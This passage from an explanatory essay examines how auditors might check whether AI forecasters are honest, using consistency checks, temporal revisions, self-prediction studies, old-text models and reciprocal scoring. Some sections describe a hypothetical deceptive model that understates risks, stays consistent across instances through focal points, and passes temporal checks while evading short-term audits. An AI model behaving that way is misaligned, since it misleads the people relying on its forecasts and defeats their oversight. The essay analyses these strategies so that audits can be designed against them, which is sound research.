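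Christiano and colleagues use the same numbers for a logical check. Under such a plan, the human simulator gives tampering a 25% chance and safety a 25% chance, but gives both together only 0.5%, when the figure would be about 6% if the two were unrelated. The honest reporter's answers show no such link, so a tester could penalize the suspicious pattern. They then offer a counterexample, a reporter that works out which patterns people can check and adjusts its answers to satisfy them. They suspect that some such reporter always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would establish the truth. They are less sure that it could do this with less computation than an honest reporter needs, and if it couldn't, training might favour honesty.

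### An earlier attempt to find truth through consistency

A method from 2022 shows how a consistency objective can settle on something other than truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed reading a model's knowledge from its internal activations, without any labels. For each yes-or-no question, a small classifier called a *probe* gives one probability, $p^+$, to the question with "yes" attached and another, $p^-$, to the question with "no" attached. Training minimizes

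$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages answers of 50% to both. The method assumes that truth has this structure and that few other features of a language model do.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can make both terms of its loss zero by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. It gives $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the feature is present and the reverse when it is absent. In one experiment, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of them sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. When the prompts included the opinion of a fictional reviewer called Alice, the probes learned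 to predict that opinion.

The proof shows that a wrong probe can get a perfect score. It doesn't show that training will find such a probe, though in these experiments it often did. The experiments used early models, and the method reads activations rather than stated forecasts. Still, Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods that rely on consistency to have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from its representation of someone else's opinion, which is also the problem with the human simulator.

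### Can a model predict its own later answers?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the answer would be an even number. On new sets of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same records of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it (49.4% against 36.6%). The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further fine-tuning. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old (35.4% against 21.7%), although it had not been trained to predict the new behaviour.

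The models failed on tasks closer to forecasting. When they had to predict a property of a long answer, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common result. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama got 74.5% of these predictions right about itself, and GPT-4o got 76.5% right about Llama.

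Later studies disagree about whether models have special knowledge of themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped to predict that behaviour more than explanations from other model families did, even when those models were stronger. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on records of their own behaviour and of each other's, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a third view, that models are good at predicting whatever resembles them and so are best at predicting themselves.

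The broadest test is also the least favourable to self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, then measured how often they did. The table shows how well different sources predicted which situations would produce more of the behaviour:

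| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The frontier models were not detectably better at predicting themselves than the smaller ones.

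None of these studies had a model predict the forecast it would make after months of real news, which is probably harder than most of their tasks. But a deceptive forecaster may need less self-knowledge than they tested for, because it only has to predict its later forecasts well enough, even if an outsider could predict them equally well. It may not even need to predict them if all its instances distort their forecasts in the same way, such as by stating half of the real forecast. Like the rescaled forecasts in the section on training, these would still satisfy the martingale property, but checking them against outcomes would quickly reveal the distortion, since events given a 30% chance would happen 60% of the time.

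### Would later instances cooperate?

People who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing an option that stands out, such as a famous station when they have to meet in an unfamiliar city. The economist Thomas Schelling called these options *focal points*, and *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models. The honest forecast is an obvious focal point for model instances that see the same evidence. To coordinate on a falsehood, they need a different focal point. "There is nothing to worry about" stands out, and so does whatever the reader already believes, but a forecast of 37% when the evidence supports 60% does not. Crude, reassuring falsehoods are therefore probably the easiest to keep up without communication.

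Binder and colleagues warned that better self-knowledge could help instances of a model coordinate with each other. They trained models to predict their own behavior, but their tests found no clear improvement in the models' ability to coordinate with copies of themselves.

A lasting deception also requires instances that give up reward for a shared goal. Under recursive forecasting, instances that maximize only their own reward will abandon the false account, by the same backward reasoning that makes honesty the best way to earn reward. Arun doubts that collusion would be severe, partly because a model can't easily shape the world just by answering the same forecasting question repeatedly, though this is easier if its forecasts are influential. A developer may also retrain the model between forecasts, and the retrained model may not share the goal.

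If a model's forecasts about the risks of AI are biased in the same direction on every date, they can agree with one another without its instances cooperating or trying to deceive anyone. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models about harmful behaviour, the models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On present evidence, a shared bias seems a more likely cause of steady but misleading forecasts than a plan that instances carry out together.

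### Why a consistent lie may be harder than the truth

Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could help detect lies, assuming it is easier for a model to be consistent when it tells the truth. Honest answers fit together because they describe the same world, but a lying model has to make its answers fit. Christiano and colleagues point out that it may be unable to predict which other questions the tester will ask. If the tester chooses them at random, the number of possible combinations of questions grows exponentially, and answering honestly could become the option that takes the least computation.

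New evidence also makes it harder for a deceptive model to stay consistent, because its wrong forecasts drift toward the truth unless it misreads the evidence too. For example, a model that understates the danger to Cavendish bananas has to play down each new report of disease. It then has to play down similar reports about other crops, or explain why such reports matter for those crops but not for bananas.

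This argument is weakest for questions that few observable facts bear on. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews 197 proposals for getting models to report what they know, considers consistency rules that stop a reporter from making up each answer separately. These rules could make it much harder for a reporter to use false answers as a code, but some facts remain almost unconstrained. An extreme example is what is happening on the far side of the moon, though a tester can avoid asking about that. Possible tampering is a harder case, because the tester wants to know whether it has occurred and the observations don't settle this. The Alignment Research Center regards a reporter's ability to exploit this lack of constraint efficiently as a further pessimistic assumption.

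Neither side of the argument has measured how much harder it is for a language model to keep a false forecast consistent over time than a true one.

### What each remedy assumes

**Hiding earlier answers.** If the later prompt contains the earlier forecast, an instance can stay consistent by copying it. Removing the forecast, along with any notes or memory that mention it, prevents this, and the old news can stay in the prompt. But an instance with the same weights and the same articles may still arrive at the same falsehood by following the same rule or bias. Beyond preventing copying, hiding answers therefore protects only against deceptions too arbitrary for the model to reinvent.

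Using a different model for the later forecast helps only if that model is competent and doesn't share the first one's aim or bias. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that it might share them, since other models' behaviour predicted a model's behaviour better than its own statements did. The similarity depended on the task. Models had difficulty with the same school subjects, but differed widely in how they followed company policies when acting as agents. An auditor should therefore measure the similarity on the kind of question at issue, instead of assuming that models from two companies are independent.

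Christiano and colleagues similarly recommend training several reporters in different ways and treating a plan as a problem if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that fails will most likely give the answer an uninformed person would have given, so a single report of tampering should count for more than it would in a majority vote. This reasoning fails if the developer has trained any of the reporters to give alarming answers. When only one model forecasts a high risk of some danger, that is a reason to investigate, but not proof that the other models are hiding something.

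**Mixing in questions that resolve soon.** Outcomes are the strongest protection, but they cover long-term forecasts only if a model that is honest about the near future is also honest about the distant future. The model can read the deadline in the question. Suppose it believes that an event has a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance of happening before 2035, but states 10% and 20%. The first forecast is honest and will score well. If 2027 passes without the event or any other news, the stated forecasts imply that the one for 2035 should now be

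$$\frac{0.20 - 0.10}{1 - 0.10} \approx 11\%,$$

while the model's real forecast is about 56%. A model that states 11% passes the temporal check as well.

Short questions can also miss a model that misleads on only a few topics. Suppose it gives a forecast of 20% for every question in an audit, but the right forecast is 50% for one question in 20 and 20% for the rest. Events would then happen only 1.5 percentage points more often overall than forecast, and the auditor would need about 2,800 unrelated outcomes for that gap to reach two standard errors. Seven outcomes would be enough if the auditor looked only at the topic on which the model misleads. The short questions should therefore concentrate on subjects where a false answer would benefit the model or its developer.

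## What if little information arrives for decades?

A temporal check can expose a wrong forecast only if news arrives that ought to change it. Such news arrives every week for a question about next spring's election, but a year of headlines may add almost no evidence about the map of Europe in 2075. In that case, an accurate model, a deceptive one and one that assigns 50% to every question will all repeat last year's answers, and the check can't distinguish them.

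### How many questions a slow audit needs

A forecast of 50% has an uncertainty of 0.25. If a year's news removes 1% of it, or 0.0025, a rational forecaster's expected squared revision is also 0.0025, so a typical revision is 5 percentage points.

Now suppose a model's forecasts are all 20 points too low. As in the example of the bills, news that removes 1% of the uncertainty also closes about 1% of the gap, so the average forecast rises by 0.2 points in a year. The auditor has to find this drift among revisions of 5 points in either direction. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, the drift must equal 2.8 standard errors, which takes

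$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.05}{0.002}\right)^2 = 4{,}900$$

unrelated questions. Elicitation noise of 5 points in each forecast triples the variance of a revision, which raises the number to 14,700. The same calculation for other amounts of news gives:

| Share of uncertainty removed between the forecasts | Typical revision | Drift | Questions needed without noise | Questions needed with noise |
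|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6 points | 0.02 points | 49,000 | about 1 million |
| 1% | 5 points | 0.2 points | 4,900 | 14,700 |
| 10% | 16 points | 2 points | 490 | 588 |
| 100% (outcome known) | 50 points | 20 points | 49 | 49 |

For comparison, FutureSearch counts about 500 resolved questions in four years of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and about 12,000 in a decade of Metaculus.

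Averaging five answers on each date cuts the number of questions needed from 14,700 to 6,860, but raises the number of forecasts from 29,400 to 68,600. This is usually worthwhile, because unrelated questions are scarce and an auditor can always have the model make more forecasts.

With 200 questions and the same noise, the smallest drift an auditor can reliably detect is 1.7 points. If only 1% of the gap closes each year, the forecasts would have to be wrong by 171 points to produce that drift, which is impossible, so passing such an audit is no evidence that the forecasts are right. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of models that read central-bank documents, recommends that audits based on forecast accuracy report the smallest effect they could have detected. Audits of revisions should do the same.

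News removes all of the uncertainty about a question by the time it resolves, so a question that resolves in 25 years loses on average 4% of its initial uncertainty each year, and the banana question loses about 12%. But most of the news may come near the end.

### Shared causes and rare news

Population, economic growth, wars and new technology affect most questions about distant dates, so revisions to the forecasts are unlikely to be independent. If the correlation between revisions is just 0.01, then by the earlier formula 4,900 questions give as much information as 98 independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that number above 100. Following the same questions for longer helps because each year brings new shocks, but at 98 a year the auditor needs 50 years to reach 4,900.

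News can also come in bursts. Suppose it arrives in one year out of 20 and removes 20% of the uncertainty, which is still 1% a year on average. In the other 19 years, forecasts shouldn't change, so the check can't distinguish a good forecast of 70% from a bad one of 10%. If the news for every question comes from a single cause, the chance of ten quiet years in a row is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, so a badly wrong model would probably look perfectly consistent for ten years.

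An auditor is better off if the bursts reach different questions in different years. About 270 of 5,400 questions then get news each year, and their forecasts drift by 4 points instead of 0.2. Those 270 are enough to detect the error despite the noise. But this works only if the auditor selects them by whether news arrived, not by whether the forecast moved, and if the arrival of news doesn't itself make the event more or less likely.

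Many years can pass without another country acquiring nuclear weapons. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) followed about 20 countries that might declare themselves nuclear powers between 1988 and 2022. The countries' status changed only in 1998, when India and then Pakistan tested weapons, and in 2006, when North Korea did.

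### How accurate are people over 25 years?

Tetlock and colleagues had asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each country was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about secessions and border changes. They scored the answers once the last deadline passed in 2022:

| | Nuclear status | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Events that happened within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
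| Experts' Brier score, all horizons | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' Brier score, all horizons | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Increase in score per extra year of horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The nuclear experts' score worsened from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25. Someone who knew in advance that 12% of the events would happen, and forecast 12% for each, would have scored about 0.105 at 25 years. On borders, experts did no better than other educated forecasters. Both groups scored about 0.15 at 25 years, while always forecasting the true base rate would have scored 0.174.

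Some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but Tetlock and colleagues warn against concluding much more. They chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and describe the questions as easy and the period as placid. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The nuclear result depends on three countries.

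Tetlock and colleagues also used each five-year forecast to calculate what the 10- and 25-year forecasts should be if the yearly risk stayed the same. Most forecasters who began at 10% or more raised their longer-term forecasts too little by this calculation. The nuclear experts came closest to the calculated figures and were also more accurate, which Tetlock and colleagues take as a sign that coherence and accuracy go together. The evidence for this is weak, since their regression found no significant effect of expertise on this kind of coherence. Departing from the calculated figures would also be reasonable if the yearly risk changed over time.

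A single event can reverse such rankings. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave nuclear war an 11% chance within 25 years, and the others gave it 18%. No nuclear war happened, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73).

Luke Muehlhauser searched for records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead for Open Philanthropy's 2019 review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Most gave no probabilities, and often nobody had planned to check them. Even precise forecasts could be hard to score. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. An auditor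 of long-term questions therefore needs a backup source for each outcome, in case the first one stops publishing.

For language models, no comparable record exists yet. Even the set of questions that Paleka and colleagues released in 2024 resolves by 2028.

### Early signs of a distant event

An auditor who can't wait for the outcome can ask about *intermediate indicators*, events that resolve soon and bear on the distant question. Suppose a model gives the banana event a 30% chance. It also gives a 40% chance that a certain disease reaches a major exporting country by 2028, and would put the banana event at 45% if it does and 20% if it doesn't. The share of the uncertainty that this indicator removes is

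$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.6 \times (0.45 - 0.20)^2}{0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 7\%.$$

That indicator is useful, but 93% of the uncertainty remains. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive". They propose having forecasters judge how informative a question would be, which at least helps an auditor choose among candidate questions.

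The indicator's outcome tests the 40% forecast directly, but not the 45% and the 20%. Tetlock and colleagues show why this matters with two imaginary forecasters in 1997. One gives North Korea's regime a 20% chance of surviving for ten years, and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other gives it a 90% chance of surviving, and a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it does. Both give an 18% chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007.

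The regime survived, so on that indicator the first forecaster scores 0.64 and the second 0.01. But after learning that it had survived, the first would have put the probability of a bomb at 90% and the second at 20%. North Korea tested one in 2006, so the scores are reversed on the bomb question. Using indicators therefore assumes that someone knows how they relate to the final event, and that knowledge is itself a long-term forecast.

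### Why pastcasting fails over decades

For a ten-year question with a known outcome, the first forecast date must be at least ten years ago. FutureSearch points out that every current model's training data covers those ten years, so its answers would draw on that data instead of being real forecasts.

Telling the model to ignore what it learned in training doesn't work. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), models given that instruction had an average Brier score of 0.11 on questions from before their knowledge cut-offs and 0.24 on questions from after them, where the outcomes weren't in their training data. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard (0.232 and 0.243). The scores of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each jumped at that model's own cut-off, which suggests the difference came from memory rather than harder questions.

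Even a model with a stated cut-off may have later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that the cut-off may apply only to the main training data, not to later feedback from users. The instructions built into a chat product can also contain newer facts. The instructions for a version of Claude with a November 2024 cut-off reportedly mentioned the January 2025 presidential inauguration.

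### Models trained only on old text

Researchers have begun to build models whose training data excludes the later decades. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and lists several others, including ChronoGPT, which has one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), He, Lv and colleagues trained models with fixed cutoff dates to answer questions in a chat, and they describe the results as a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy.

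An auditor could ask the 1999 model about an event before 2020, then add the news of the next ten years to the prompt and ask the same model again.

Models with much earlier cut-offs allow longer horizons. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. As a first look at how well it anticipates the future, they measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Surprise is a poor substitute for a forecast because an unfamiliar word can cause it as easily as an unexpected event. Levine and colleagues plan further tests of forecasting.

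Keeping later text out of a historical training set is also hard. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found that their TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Their filter had dated some journals by the year the series began, so it let in volumes printed decades later. The Decoder reports, in *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026), that talkie predicts that a second world war is unlikely. Yet according to Levine and colleagues, the same model has learned some details of that war and of the United Nations. One answer that shows no later knowledge therefore doesn't prove that no later text leaked in.

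Luo and colleagues tested several such models on 1,744 historical events. The best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some further facts for 6.2% of the events before its cut-off, and talkie did so for 34.5%. For later events, neither exceeded 0.1%. The low scores for later events do not rule out leaks, because a model that recalls so little of what it was meant to learn will also recall little of what leaked in.

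Weak recall also makes these models poor stand-ins for current ones. Using them to test decades of forecasting assumes that the results carry over to far more capable models and that the twentieth century is representative of the future. The test would also need a lot of news in the prompt, but TypewriterLM can read only 8,192 tokens at a time, roughly 6,000 words. Someone would have to summarize ten years of events in that space, and a modern editor's knowledge of which events turned out to matter could influence which ones they include.

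If the models improve, they may be most useful for testing the temporal check itself. Because the outcomes are already known, researchers could see whether the models whose forecasts drifted least over the first ten years were the most accurate after 30 years. Luo and colleagues have so far mentioned retrospective forecasting only as a future direction.

### Comparing forecasters with one another

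*Reciprocal scoring* replaces the later forecast with other people's present forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021) divide skilled forecasters into two separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, which the organizers can pay immediately, even for a question about the next century.

The scheme doesn't check answers against the actual outcome, so people can agree on a bad answer. In one of Karger and colleagues' examples, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once they agree, none of them gains by changing their answer alone.

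Karger and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, only the careful answer is stable. At least one forecaster must always do the work, the others must know this, and everyone must expect careful work to lead to the same answer. Forecasters also must not expect the other group to be biased, because they would then earn more by copying the bias. Karger and colleagues rely on people with strong track records to prevent this, but according to Open Philanthropy, most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead.

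Private information is a further problem, because someone who has read an obscure article has no reason to use it if the other group hasn't seen it. Large groups that share what they find reduce this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%.

In a randomized experiment, people scored this way were as accurate as people scored against outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with neither incentive. Karger and colleagues could measure accuracy only on questions with outcomes, so applying the result to forecasts decades ahead requires extrapolation. In a second study, they used the method to rank 13 US pandemic policies by their effect on deaths.

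Of the assumptions behind reciprocal scoring, the independence of the groups is the weakest for language models. Two groups of copies of one model would agree almost automatically. Models from different companies are more independent, but Levine and colleagues point out that all modern models have learned, directly or indirectly, from the web. If the web makes all their forecasts on some subject 20 points too low, each model wins its prize by staying 20 points too low. A temporal check would eventually show some drift as news arrived, which reciprocal scoring on a single day could not.
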